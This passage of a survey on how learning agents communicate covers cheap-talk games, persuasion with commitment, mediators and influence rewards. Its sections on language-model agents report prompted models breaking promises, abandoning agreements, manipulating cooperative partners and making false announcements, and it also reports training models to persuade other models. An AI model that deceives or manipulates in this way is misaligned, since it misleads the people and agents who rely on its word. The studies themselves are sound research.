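| 0.9 | 0.01 | 7 | 2.55 | 96% |

Small weights also help. A third message becomes possible once w exceeds one sixth, and below that the single cut still moves towards the middle, where it gives Bob more information. But the calculation gives only the best code that the rewards permit, and the agents still have to find it. Babbling remains possible at any w.

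The designer could also mix Bob's reward. If Bob gives weight v to Alice's original payoff, his best point moves to x + vb, and the gap between the two agents shrinks to (1 − w − v)b. When both weights are one half, the conflict disappears and the agents become a team that aims for the point halfway between their original targets. The drawback for the designer is that Bob now deliberately walks past the prize.

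### Do learning agents reach these equilibria?

Two studies of the Crawford–Sobel game reached different conclusions about whether trial and error leads to one of these equilibria.

Condorelli and Furlan had two independent learners play the game on a grid. The prize could be at six points, 0.2 apart. The sender had six messages and the receiver had eleven stopping points. Each agent kept a table of the estimated reward for each choice in each situation, updated it after every round, and usually made the choice with the highest estimate. Exploration fell towards zero during training. Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias from 0 to 0.5.

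Every run converged, typically in under a million rounds, and most ended in an equilibrium. The exceptions occurred mainly near the biases where the set of equilibria changes, and even there neither agent could have gained more than about 0.00085 on average by switching to its best response. The messages carried less information as the bias grew. Between biases of 0.1 and 0.3, the agents reached either the most informative equilibrium or the next most informative one. Above 0.3, babbling is the only equilibrium on this grid. Slower cooling, which gave the agents more time to explore, brought the results closer to the best equilibrium.

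With points 0.2 apart, a sender whose bias is below 0.1 gains nothing by naming the next point up, because that would overshoot its own best point by more than an honest report would undershoot it. Full honesty is therefore an equilibrium at these small biases, but the agents reached it only when the bias was nearly zero. By contrast, human senders in laboratory versions of the game usually reveal more than the most informative equilibrium predicts.

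Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, paired a similar learning sender with a much more capable receiver, which knows the sender's current policy, including how often it sends a message at random, and always stops at the average position that the message implies. They have in mind a rental platform whose software learns to advise hosts on prices, while the hosts quickly work out how to read the advice.

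With no bias, babbling does not last against such a receiver. If the sender happens to use one symbol slightly more often when the prize is at 0.2, the receiver immediately responds to that symbol by stopping slightly closer to 0.2. This raises the sender's reward for using the symbol there, so the sender uses it there more often. Alice had no such incentive to strengthen a weak hint in the game with doors, where the prize was on the left 70% of the time, because a weak hint could not change Bob's choice.

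Calvano and colleagues proved a lower limit on how informative the messages must be if learning settles. For their baseline grid of 21 points, the sender secures at least 98% of the gain from full honesty over babbling. In 1,000 simulations that started from babbling, this share ranged from 98.0% to 99.5%. Runs that started from full honesty moved away from it, ending between 98.5% and 99.7%, because the agents explore. The receiver allows for the chance that any message is an accident, so it stops a little nearer the middle than the message indicates. The sender learns to exaggerate to compensate, and prizes near each end of the corridor come to share messages.

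Calvano and colleagues proved that if the sender's bias exceeds half the distance between grid points, the sender has no chance of settling on any equilibrium. They had already shown that the sender can settle only close to an equilibrium. Together, these results imply that the code keeps changing for ever.

Their simulations, at biases of 0.1 and 0.2, show how this happens. Prizes near the right end share one or a few messages. To the left of that region, the sender almost reveals the exact position, but at each point it learns to use the message for a point further right, because the receiver's response to that message suits it better. The messages' meanings therefore drift left. Eventually the sender uses the message that once stood for the left end only by accident, so the receiver treats it as uninformative and stops in the middle. The sender then starts using it for prizes near the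 middle, and the cycle continues.

Although the code never stops changing, both agents earned more on average than in the best equilibrium. The receiver's loss equals the uncertainty that the messages leave, so the sender was conveying more useful information than any equilibrium allows. Economists have also found learning algorithms that earn more than equilibrium payoffs in pricing games, where customers bear the cost.

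### Which assumptions matter

| | Condorelli and Furlan | Calvano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver | Learns by trial and error, at the sender's pace | Always responds optimally to the sender's current policy |
| Exploration | Fades to zero | Falls to a low level but never stops |
| Grid | 6 points | 21 points |
| Outcome with a bias | Mostly settles on an equilibrium | Never settles |
| Information with a bias | At most about what equilibrium allows | More than equilibrium allows |

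A small calculation shows why permanent exploration matters. Suppose that Alice and Bob have the two-message code for a bias of 0.1, and that Alice also has a third symbol, which she sends only by accident. Accidents are equally likely wherever the prize is, so if Bob knows this, he stops at 0.5 when he sees the symbol. With the prize at 0.3, stopping at 0.5 leaves him 0.1 from Alice's best point, while either regular message leaves him 0.25 away. Alice does better with the third symbol for every prize between 0.225 and 0.475, and once she starts to use it, the two-message code no longer holds.

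When exploration fades to zero, Bob stops receiving the spare symbol and no longer has any evidence about what it means. When Condorelli and Furlan gave the sender more messages than it needed, the receiver ended up responding to the unused ones in ways that gave the sender no reason to try them, which keeps the equilibrium in place.

The receiver's speed probably explains why a changing code can still be useful. A receiver that keeps up can read each new version as it appears, while one that lags is decoding an old version. In the door game with opposed rewards, Bob learns no faster than Alice, and her circling symbols don't help him. Calvano and colleagues report that their results also hold for a receiver that has to learn, provided it learns faster than the sender. They expect less information to get through if the receiver learns more slowly.

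Comparing the two requires some caution. A bias of 0.1 is a mild conflict on a grid with steps of 0.2, where it only just rules out full honesty, but a sharper one on a grid with steps of 0.05. In addition, the result that cycling beats equilibrium comes from simulations at two levels of bias, while the absence of a stable outcome is a theorem.

A designer who does not know whether the agents' interests conflict cannot choose one rate of reducing exploration that suits both cases. Calvano and colleagues found that when interests coincided, reducing exploration very slowly nearly always led to full honesty. When interests differed, slower reduction eventually made the sender worse off.

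### Negotiators who learn to say nothing

Small tables of estimates are easy to analyse but very different from the neural networks that most researchers train. The best-known early test with networks, in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), had a discouraging result. Two agents had to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, and each had its own private values for the three items. They took turns proposing a division, and either could end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. If they ran out of turns, both got nothing.

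The agents could have two kinds of channel. One showed each agent the other's actual proposals, which were binding if accepted. The other was for cheap talk and carried strings of symbols with no initial meaning. Self-interested agents were rewarded only for their own items. "Prosocial" agents were rewarded for the pair's total, which amounts to setting both w and v to one half, so they were a team. The table gives the total reward as a share of the maximum the pair could have earned.

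| Agents | Cheap talk only | No channel |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Prosocial | 0.99 | 0.95 |

Cheap talk did not help the self-interested pairs, whose messages mostly repeated a single symbol. With visible proposals, such agents learned to split the items fairly. The prosocial pairs used cheap talk to reach nearly the best possible division. Cao and colleagues trained a classifier to guess the agents' private values from the transcripts. For prosocial pairs, it was right about the second agent's values 81% of the time and the first agent's 26% of the time, against 20% by chance. The second agent had become the speaker and the first the listener. For self-interested pairs, the classifier's figures were 25% and 21%.

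Cao and colleagues took this as support for the view that language needs cooperation. They suggested that the agents' interests were too far apart, and that playing the game once, with no memory of earlier games, removed any penalty for lying.

Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021) disputed this in *Emergent Communication under Competition*. They first checked whether partial conflict prevents networks from learning to communicate. In their game, the sender sees a target on a circle, and the receiver's target is a fixed number of degrees further round, called the bias. The receiver sees neither target and picks a point after getting one symbol from the sender. Each agent's loss is the angle between that point and its own target. At a bias of 0° the agents' interests are identical, and at 180° one agent's gain is exactly the other's loss. Without communication, each agent's average loss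 is 90°.

The networks communicated at low and moderate bias, but the benefit shrank steadily as the bias grew and was negligible by 120°. These figures come from the best of 100 training configurations at each level of bias, so they show that ordinary training can succeed under partial conflict, but not how often it does. The policies generally never settled, though the agents kept their errors low, which resembles the cycling that Calvano and colleagues later found.

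Noukhovitch and colleagues investigated why the negotiators failed by rebuilding the game with help from the original researchers. Without a channel, the agent that moved first took nearly everything, and adding cheap talk made no difference. To find out whether the agents were unable to communicate or had learned not to, they replaced the cheap-talk symbols with a simple device that let each agent reveal or hide each part of its current proposal, which made revealing everything trivially easy to learn. The second agent tended to reveal its proposals, while the first hid all of its own.

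This makes sense for an agent that already wins without communicating. The first agent got less when proposals were visible, so it had an incentive to keep the other uninformed. The researchers then changed the game so that an agent accepted by repeating the other's last proposal exactly, instead of by sending a separate signal. That made it much harder to exploit a partner that agreed to anything, and both agents did badly without communication. Self-interested agents now learned to use cheap talk, and both earned more than they did without it, although training was unstable and they missed much of the possible reward.

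The argument is convincing for the rebuilt game. It is less certain for the original, because Noukhovitch and colleagues could not reproduce the original cheap-talk results, in which the agents took turns claiming all the items. The rule change still shows that a designer can sometimes get competing agents to communicate by removing the advantage one of them gains by staying silent, without giving either a stake in the other's reward.

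### When information gets through against the sender's interest

In the circle game, Noukhovitch and colleagues also tried messages that were real numbers instead of symbols from a fixed vocabulary. With these messages, at biases of 120° and 150°, the receiver landed almost exactly on its own target, while the sender's error was close to the full bias. That is worse than the 90° the sender would have averaged if its messages had carried no information. The usual measure is the sum of the two agents' errors, which doesn't show this imbalance, and by that measure communication seemed to improve even under strong conflict.

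The receiver had learned to extract the target from messages that the sender would have done better to make uninformative. Noukhovitch and colleagues call this manipulation, following biologists and philosophers who study signalling, and reserve the word communication for cases where both sides benefit. A sender can also manipulate a receiver. Condorelli and Furlan found a possible case of this but no convincing explanation for it. When low positions of the prize were more likely than high ones, their receiver earned less than it would have by ignoring the messages, and the sender earned more.

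Manipulation involves positive signalling and positive listening just as communication does, so neither condition distinguishes the two, and nor does the total reward. Suppose the bias is 120°. If the receiver stops at its own target, the errors are 0° and 120°. If it stops halfway between the targets, both errors are 60°. The total is 120° in both cases. Noukhovitch and colleagues therefore suggest, only as a rule of thumb, choosing between training configurations by the sum of the squared errors, which is 14,400 in the first case and 7,200 in the second. Distinguishing manipulation from communication requires comparing each agent separately with how it does when no information passes.

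The form of the message does not by itself determine whether communication is manipulative or benefits both agents. Some configurations with discrete symbols produced manipulation, and a different design with real-valued messages produced mutually beneficial communication.

### Language models that bargain and make promises

Agents built on language models do not need to invent a code, so the remaining questions are whether they have reason to be truthful and whether their partners should believe them. Three relevant studies from 2026 had existing models play by following instructions in a prompt, without training them on the game. The results therefore reflect the prompt and habits from earlier training, rather than what the models would eventually learn from the game's rewards.

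In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had pairs of models share a limited stock of resources, such as wood and stone. Each agent had private projects that needed particular combinations of resources. Each could send up to five messages before both made their purchases simultaneously. If they asked for more of any resource than was available, both got nothing for that round. The researchers set the level of conflict by dividing the best possible joint reward by the sum of what each agent could earn with the whole stock to itself. At a ratio of 1.0, both agents could earn their maximum, while at 0.5 they could together earn at most half of that sum.

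| Ratio | Share of best joint reward, no talk | Share of best joint reward, with talk | Rounds within supply, no talk | Rounds within supply, with talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (competitive) | 18.0% | 63.2% | 21.8% | 69.5% |
| 0.8 | 29.0% | 75.3% | 33.0% | 81.2% |
| 1.0 (compatible) | 56.8% | 87.2% | 61.5% | 91.2% |

Talk helped more when the agents competed than when their goals were compatible. This seems to contradict the Crawford–Sobel result, but the games pose different problems. In the corridor, Alice gains by shifting Bob's beliefs a little. In the resource game, even rivals share a strong interest in not asking for the same wood, and a message such as "I'll take six" is worth believing because both lose if it is false. Talk helps them avoid that loss, however much they disagree about who should get more.

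In 41.7% of the rounds where the agents overdrew the supply, a language model acting as judge found that an agent had abandoned an agreement. Some of these cases look more like forgetting than deceit. The agent that had proposed a split worked out a new allocation in its private notes without referring to its own proposal. Other cases look more strategic, with an agent dropping its own accepted plan once it noticed a more rewarding option.

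Yao and colleagues also gave one pair of models, Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, full details of each other's projects before they talked. Joint efficiency rose from 79.6% to 85.3%, but the judge still found abandoned agreements in 13.8% of rounds, compared with 14.8% without these details.

*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) used the repeated prisoner's dilemma to measure how much a promise reveals. In each round, each player chooses to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 5 and its partner gets 0. A player's choice was flipped at random in a tenth of cases, so its partner could not be sure whether a defection was deliberate. All the agents were copies of Gemma-3-12B, prompted to be neutral, benevolent or deceptive.

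The researchers calculated the mutual information between an agent's message and its next action, given the actions already visible. The maximum here is 1 bit.

| Prompted character | Bits about the next action | Promises to cooperate that the agent broke |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.49 | 1.1% |
| Benevolent | 0.50 | 0% |
| Deceptive | 0.02 | 84% |

The deceptive agents conveyed so little because they said much the same thing whatever they did. They promised cooperation in 89% of the rounds in which they defected and 75% of those in which they cooperated. If one treats each message as either a promise or no promise, those percentages imply about 0.02 bits, which matches the measured value. Constant lying would have been informative, like Alice's habit of stepping away from the prize.

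The neutral agents' honesty is harder to interpret. Their prompt gave them no motive beyond their own payoff, and lying carried no direct penalty, yet they almost never broke a promise. Because the game is repeated, a selfish player has some reason to protect its reputation. The model may also have a habit of honesty, which further training on the game's rewards might strengthen or weaken. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

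Messages also changed the partners' behaviour. After both had defected, neutral agents returned to cooperation with probability 0.22 when they could talk and 0.09 when they could not. In a second game, four agents shared a supply of apples, and some had to give up harvesting to clean up pollution or the supply would collapse. Tirapongprasert and colleagues placed one deceptive agent among three benevolent ones. The table gives the average payoff per round.

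| | Deceptive agent | Each benevolent agent | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without messages | 3.76 | 2.14 | 10.18 |
| With messages | 7.13 | 1.38 | 11.27 |

The channel raised the group total but left each benevolent agent worse off, which makes this manipulation in the sense that Noukhovitch and colleagues use. Across the games with messages, deceptive agents promised to clean in 43.1% of the rounds in which they harvested. In the Crawford–Sobel equilibria, a receiver discounts messages from a sender with a motive to mislead, but here the benevolent agents cleaned more often than they did without messages. They had little means of retaliating, since a benevolent agent that stopped cleaning would have hurt the whole group.

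Total and individual outcomes also diverged in a larger simulation by Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*. Twenty agents built on GPT-5 mini competed for resources, could attack their neighbours, and drew on a common stock. If the stock ran out, the game ended for everybody. When the agents could announce whom they planned to attack next, the share of runs that ended in extinction fell from 40% to 7%. However, the number of attacks did not fall (303 per run without announcements, 334 with them), and the average share of agents that survived dropped from 65% to 35%. Some agents made false announcements even when the prompt did not mention lying. Explicit permission to lie mainly increased bluffs (announcing an attack and not making it) and diversions (naming the wrong target). It had less effect on surprise attacks against neighbours an agent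 had promised to leave alone.

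## Can commitment or a mediator make messages credible?

In the corridor game, Alice would do better if Bob could rely on her to tell the truth, but a promise alone won't convince him. She needs a commitment, which means that before she learns the facts, she binds herself to a rule for how her messages will depend on them.

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out what a sender should commit to. The sender chooses a signalling scheme, a rule that gives the probability of each message in each situation. The receiver sees the rule and then a message, updates its beliefs correctly, and does whatever is best for itself. The sender loses nothing by using only messages that each recommend one action, provided the receiver is always willing to follow the recommendation.

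Economists call this proviso the obedience constraint. Averaged over the situations in which the sender recommends an action, that action must pay the receiver at least as well as any other. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential Information Design*, write it in essentially this form:

Σₛ P(s) φ(a | s) [u(s, a) − u(s, a′)] ≥ 0 for all actions a and a′

Here P(s) is the probability of situation s, φ(a | s) is the probability that the sender recommends action a in that situation, and u is the receiver's payoff.

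### Letters of recommendation

A professor writes letters for students, one third of whom are strong. An employer gains 1 from hiring a strong student, loses 1 from hiring a weak one, and gets 0 if it doesn't hire. The professor gains 1 from any hire. Without letters the employer hires nobody, because it would lose an average of 1/3 per hire.

Suppose the professor commits to recommending every strong student and a share x of the weak ones. The obedience constraint for "hire" is

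1/3 − (2/3)x ≥ 0, or x ≤ ½

The constraint for "don't hire" always holds, since every student without a recommendation is weak.

| Share of weak students recommended | Recommended students who are strong | Share of all students hired | Employer's payoff per student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/4 | 67% | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 1/2 | 50% | 2/3 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 40% | 0 | 0 |

If the professor is fully honest, a third of the students are hired. Recommending half the weak students as well doubles that, but leaves the employer no better off than if it hired nobody. At exactly one half, the employer is indifferent to hiring a recommended student, so a careful professor would recommend slightly fewer. Each letter still carries about 0.25 bits of information, compared with 0.92 for an honest letter, and the employer acts on it. Both positive signalling and positive listening are therefore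 present, but the receiver gains nothing from the information.

If the professor can't commit to the scheme, they will write every student whichever letter gets more students hired. The employer then learns nothing from the letters, so it hires nobody.

Mixing the rewards has a different effect here than in the corridor, where even a small weight on Bob's payoff made Alice's messages more informative. If the professor's reward gives weight w to the employer's payoff, the professor gains (1 − w) − w = 1 − 2w when the employer hires a weak student. This is positive while w is below one half, so a committed professor still recommends half the weak students. Once w is above one half, the professor is fully honest.

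### Training a sender to persuade

In the theory, the receiver sees the scheme the sender has chosen, so that scheme determines what the messages mean. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that this rules out babbling. Agents trained from scratch are not shown the scheme. Lin, Li and colleagues (2023) tried to reach the same outcome through learning in *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

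In each round of their model, the Markov signalling game, the sender observes the full state of the environment, while the receiver observes only part of it. The sender sends a cheap-talk message, and the receiver chooses an action based on the message and its own observation. The state and the action then determine both agents' rewards and the probabilities of the next state.

Lin and colleagues made two changes to ordinary training. The first is an update rule for the sender that they call the signalling gradient:

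∇V ∝ E[ W(s, a) · (∇ log φ(σ | s, o) + ∇ log π(a | o, σ)) ]

The gradients are with respect to the sender's parameters, σ is the message, o is the receiver's observation and π is the receiver's policy. W(s, a) is the sender's expected future reward once the receiver takes action a in state s. The first term in the inner brackets is the REINFORCE update applied to messages. The second measures how a small change in the sender's parameters would alter the message and so shift the receiver's action. Training computes this term with a smooth approximation to the discrete message and passes gradients back through the receiver's network, much as DIAL does. DIAL uses those gradients to reduce the receiver's error, whereas this method weights them by the sender's own reward, so the sender stays selfish.

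Lin and colleagues argue that the ordinary update is biased because it leaves out the receiver's action. This seems wrong when the receiver's policy is fixed, because the receiver is then part of the environment and its response already affects the sender's reward. The second term may still help in practice, because it corrects the sender directly, while REINFORCE uses only noisy rewards.

The second change concerns obedience. With one message per action, a receiver can only follow the advice or ignore it. Early in training the advice is close to random, so following it is often costly, and the receiver learns to ignore the sender before the sender has learned anything useful. Lin and colleagues therefore let messages describe the state instead of dictating an action. There can then be many more messages than actions, and the receiver can work out its own use for each. Their extended obedience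 constraint compares messages with one another:

Σₛ d(s) φ(σ | s, o) Σₐ [π(a | o, σ) − π(a | o, σ′)] W_R(s, a) ≥ 0 for all messages σ and σ′

Here d(s) is how often state s occurs under the current policies, and W_R is the receiver's expected future reward. When the receiver gets σ, its usual response to σ must give it at least as much expected reward as its usual response to σ′ would. Training penalises the sender in proportion to any violation. For the professor, the constraint is again x ≤ ½. If the receiver responds to all messages in the same way, the bracket is zero, so the constraint does not exclude babbling and only has an effect once the receiver responds differently to different messages.

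The first experiment was the letter game, with at least 15 runs per method. The table lists the theoretical payoffs for the outcome each method reached.

| Training method | Outcome | Professor | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | Nobody hired | 0 | 0 |
| Signalling gradient | Nobody hired | 0 | 0 |
| DIAL | Honest letters | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Policy gradient with obedience constraints | Best for the professor | Almost 2/3 | Barely above 0 |
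| Signalling gradient with obedience constraints | Best for the professor | Almost 2/3 | Barely above 0 |

The constraints accounted for the whole difference in results, and the extra gradient term had no effect. Lin and colleagues consider this reasonable in a game where one student does not affect the next. The game also had two messages for two actions, so it does not test their argument for richer messages.

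The second experiment, Reaching Goals, used 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 grids, each with one red and one green apple. The sender saw the whole grid but could not move, while the receiver moved around it seeing only its own position. The sender was rewarded when the receiver reached the red apple, and the receiver was rewarded for reaching the green one. At each of 50 steps, both also received a penalty that grew with the receiver's distance from their own apple. The researchers multiplied rewards by 20 and penalties by 5 on the small grid, and by 12 and 3.5 on the large one. They conclude from the learning curves that the signalling gradient was essential in this task, where each move affects later ones. They give no final scores, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge. On the small grid, the sender earned less when the receiver could also see the green apple.

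The designer supplies the commitment in Lin and colleagues' method, although they say that the method lifts the commitment assumption. A professor trained only on its own reward ended up with no students hired. The designer also penalised the successful professor for letters that the employer would regret following. Computing the penalty requires access to the receiver's policy and an estimate of its rewards, which is easy to get in a simulator but unlikely between competing firms. The researchers expect the trained sender to persuade any rational receiver it meets later. But the symbol that meant "strong" varied between runs, so an employer from one run could take a letter from another run's professor to mean the opposite until it adapted.

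### How the receiver can get a share

The professor's best scheme is fragile as well as ungenerous. Suppose 30% of students are strong instead of a third. If the professor still recommends half the weak ones, a recommended student is more likely to be weak than strong, so the employer ignores every letter and the hiring rate drops from 2/3 to zero. Recommending 40% of the weak students would have been safe in both cases, with 60% of all students hired if a third were strong and 58% if 30% were.

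Wu and colleagues built this caution into a learning algorithm. Their sender can commit to a scheme for advising a stream of receivers, each of which maximises only its own immediate payoff. The sender does not initially know how likely the different situations are, so it gives advice that would be worth following even if its estimates were somewhat off. It also uses optimistic estimates of its own unknown rewards, which makes it explore. The researchers proved that its total shortfall against the best scheme grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero. A receiver may also have its own source of information that the sender cannot see. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) covers the case of two actions and a fixed outside source, and uses a form of binary search to learn how the receiver responds.

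A designer can also require the advice to leave the receiver better off by some margin ε. Lin and colleagues measured honesty as the difference between the professor's probability of sending a given symbol for a strong student and for a weak one. The difference is 1 for honest letters and about 0.5 for the scheme that is best for the professor. Honesty rose with ε until ε was about 0.15, and above that the professor was close to fully honest.

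The receiver may be able to win a share for itself. An employer that cares about future hires could turn down recommended students now, at little or no loss, to push the professor towards honesty later. Lin and colleagues recognise this possibility but did not train such a receiver. Earlier work they cite proved that finding the best scheme against a far-sighted receiver is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

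Competition between senders is another source of gains. Gundogan and Bastopcu (2026), in *Timely Persuasion with Opposing Senders*, study senders that always tell the truth but choose how often to report. Suppose a road opens and closes at random, each at a rate of once an hour, and a driver who hears nothing assumes it is closed. The driver scores 0.6 per hour while correctly believing the road is closed and 0.4 per hour while correctly believing it is open. Without reports, the driver averages 0.3 per hour because the road is closed half the time. The first sender wants the driver to believe the road is open. It commits to one reporting rate for when the road is open and another for when it is closed, and the two rates can total at most 1 per hour.

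With these numbers in their formulas, the first sender does best by splitting its budget evenly. The driver then believes the road is open half the time and still averages 0.3, the same as without reports. Now add a rival that wants the driver to believe the road is closed. If the rival's budget is 0.5, it does better to stay silent. Its reports of closures would be enough to keep the driver listening, so the first sender could spend its whole budget on reporting openings, and the driver would believe the road is open 62.5% of the time. If the rival's budget is 2, it does send reports. The driver then believes the road is open 40% of the time, and the driver's average rises to 0.36. A single sender with the combined budget of 3 would have left that average at 0.3. These results assume a driver who either ignores all reports or always believes the latest one.

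### What a mediator adds

A mediator can help even when neither agent has any private information at the start. In the game of chicken, Alice and Bob drive towards each other and each either swerves or goes straight. Garrido-Merchán gives these payoffs, with Alice's first:

| | Bob swerves | Bob goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Alice swerves | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Alice goes straight | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

If the drivers choose independently, there are three equilibria. In two of them, one driver swerves and the other goes straight, for a total payoff of 9. In the third, each swerves with probability 2/3, for an average total payoff of 9.333. Both swerving would give a total of 12, but then either driver could gain by going straight instead.

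Suppose a mediator now draws a pair of actions at random. Half the time it picks both drivers swerving, a quarter of the time only Alice swerving, and a quarter of the time only Bob swerving. It tells each driver only their own action. If Alice hears "straight", she can infer that Bob will swerve, so she gets 7 by going straight and 6 by swerving. If she hears "swerve", the chance that Bob will also swerve is 2/3. Swerving then gives her ⅔ × 6 + ⅓ × 2 = 4.667 on average, and going straight gives her ⅔ × 7 = 4.667, so she has no reason to disobey. The same holds for Bob, so the obedience constraint is met for both agents. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium.

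The average total is 10.5, the most that any scheme of this kind can achieve. The mixed equilibrium's total is 2.667 lower than the total when both swerve, and Garrido-Merchán calculates that the shared random signal recovers 1.167 of this. The designer would have to change the game to recover the rest.

In training, the mediator can be as simple as a random number drawn before each episode and a table that turns it into one instruction per agent. The instructions have to be private, because if both drivers could see the whole draw, each would go straight whenever both were told to swerve. A fully public signal can only switch them between equilibria that already exist, so the total could not exceed 9.333. The agents also still need the signal after training, so they can no longer run independently.

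A mediator may collect a private report of what each agent knows and give each agent a private recommendation in return. Garrido-Merchán notes that a central module that collects and redistributes messages is such a mediator, but that each agent must be willing to report truthfully and to follow its recommendation, and that a trainable channel does not ensure truthful reports. In the letter game, the professor would give the mediator the same report for every student, whichever led to the most hires, so the mediator would learn nothing about any of them to pass on. A mediator would help there only if it had its own evidence, such as exam results.

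### What could bind an agent that keeps learning?

A mediator's fixed table is easier to trust than a neural network that is still training. Once the employer trusts the professor's letters, an update that makes the professor recommend a few more weak students raises the professor's reward until the employer adjusts. Garrido-Merchán writes that "a leader that can be retrained is not committed". Whether a promise is credible therefore depends on who controls the training.

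Freezing the sender's weights is the obvious way to commit it to a policy, but the receiver must also know that the weights are frozen and how the policy behaves. Kamenica and Gentzkow list human institutions that serve a similar purpose, such as laws that require prosecutors to disclose evidence, schools' published grading rules, public registers of clinical trials, and product tests that customers can watch. They also proved that the sender need not promise to reveal every result, so long as it cannot fake results and the receiver knows which test it ran. For software agents, records that the receiver can verify might therefore work as well as a binding promise to reveal everything.

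If nobody announces the scheme, the receiver has to infer it from experience. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) studies how schemes designed for a fully informed receiver deteriorate in this case, and derives a minimum number of samples that the receiver needs. The letter game suggests why. Suppose each employer follows the letters only if at least half of the last 20 recommended students proved strong. If the professor recommends half the weak students, about 41% of employers will see a worse record by chance and stop hiring, which cuts the average hiring rate from 0.67 to 0.39. If the professor recommends only a quarter of them, 4% of employers stop and the average is 0.48. Complete honesty gives 0.33. So a professor who has to earn trust from a short record should be more honest than the theory's optimal scheme, though not completely honest. A record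 is also weak evidence about a sender whose policy has changed since.

A commitment may hold only some of the time. *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment* (2026) models one that binds or fails to bind depending on a hidden random event. Suppose the professor's rule binds with probability q, and otherwise every student gets a recommendation. The employer will follow the letters only if

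q·x + (1 − q) ≤ ½

With q = 0.75, the rule can recommend at most a third of the weak students, to make up for the quarter of cases in which it fails. If q is below one half, even an honest rule cannot make the letters credible. The employer could not use the letters and the students' later performance to distinguish the professor with q = 0.75 from one who is always bound and recommends half the weak students. The paper identifies the same general problem, in which different hidden arrangements produce identical observations.

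Reputation can replace commitment when one long-lived sender meets many short-lived receivers, but Lin and colleagues point out that the receivers need a way to warn one another. Otherwise the sender can claim one scheme and use another each time. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) proves that if the receiver has a suitable action with which to punish the sender, there is an equilibrium in which the sender earns as much as it would with commitment. The proof does not show that agents would find this equilibrium by trial and error, and the letter game gives some reason to doubt that they would, since the professor trained without constraints ended up babbling.

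### Language models trained to persuade

Recent work has trained language models as senders without any form of commitment. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) turned collections of human debates into games in which one model tries to persuade another to agree more with a claim. The sender's reward is the value it gets from the receiver's final stance, minus the value it could have expected without a message. The receiver stays fixed while the sender learns. After training, the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was about as persuasive as much larger models without this training, and its gains carried over to receivers built on other models.

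It is unclear how much of this is persuasion in the sense of Kamenica and Gentzkow. Their receiver can't be fooled on average. The professor's letters leave the employer with a belief of 50% about two thirds of the students and 0% about the rest, which averages out to the true one third. Cheng and You's training doesn't impose this constraint on the receiver's beliefs. The sender gets more reward whenever the receiver's stance moves its way, whatever the facts, and the receiver is fixed, so it can't learn to discount what it reads. The sender may have learned which facts to disclose, or what this kind of receiver believes too readily. In a check with 45 people and 149 transcripts, the receiver's changes of mind were mostly reasonable in direction and size. That makes gross gullibility less likely, but it doesn't show that the receiver would still be persuaded if it could learn from outcomes.

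The choice of training partner also affects what the sender learns. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) trained three models as senders, either against receivers that update their beliefs by Bayes' rule or against a mixture of these and less rational receivers. Senders trained on the mixture changed receivers' beliefs more on cases held back from training. Case studies suggest they learned to emphasise causal links, anticipate counterarguments and use weak evidence more carefully.

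## Which rewards get agents to share and to listen?

Rewarding a sender for persuasion does not ensure that it informs anyone. A shared reward for getting the task right is the obvious way to get agents to inform one another, but it may not be enough to start communication. Eccles and colleagues found that, with only this reward, all 50 of their digit-summing pairs failed to learn a code.

Designers can instead reward communication directly, but they then have to decide what to reward. They could reward a message for depending on what the sender knows, for changing what the listener does, or for bringing the listener closer to the truth. Rewarding one of these does not guarantee the others.

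### Rewarding influence

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, paid agents for changing what other agents do. At each step an agent receives

r = α·e + β·c

where e is the ordinary reward from the environment, c is the influence reward, and α and β are weights.

To calculate c for Alice, the training procedure starts with Bob's probability of each action after the step she took. It then works out what those probabilities would have been after each other step she could have taken, leaving everything that Bob sees and remembers unchanged. Averaging over her possible steps, weighted by how likely she was to take each, gives the policy Bob would show if he knew nothing about her step. The influence reward is the KL divergence of his actual policy from this average:

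c = KL( p(b | a, s) ‖ Σ p(a′ | s) p(b | a′, s) )

Here a is Alice's step, b is Bob's action, s is Bob's situation, and the sum runs over Alice's possible steps a′. If several agents can react to her, c is the sum of her influence on each of them.

Suppose Bob opens the door that Alice steps towards 90% of the time. If she steps left half the time, his average policy is an even split, and either step earns her 0.53 bits. If she steps left only one time in ten, a step left earns 1.79 bits, because it moves Bob a long way from his usual behaviour, while a step right earns 0.04, for an average of 0.21 bits. Jaques and colleagues proved that this average always equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions in the given situation. The causal influence of communication (CIC), which detects listening, is the same kind of quantity. Here the quantity is used to reward the sender, and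 its formula does not include the prize.

The researchers tested the reward in two games for five agents, each trained on its own reward of 1 per apple. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and an agent cannot harvest while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, so agents that pick too fast destroy the supply. Both games are mixed-motive settings because each agent gains in the short run by leaving the cleaning or the restraint to others.

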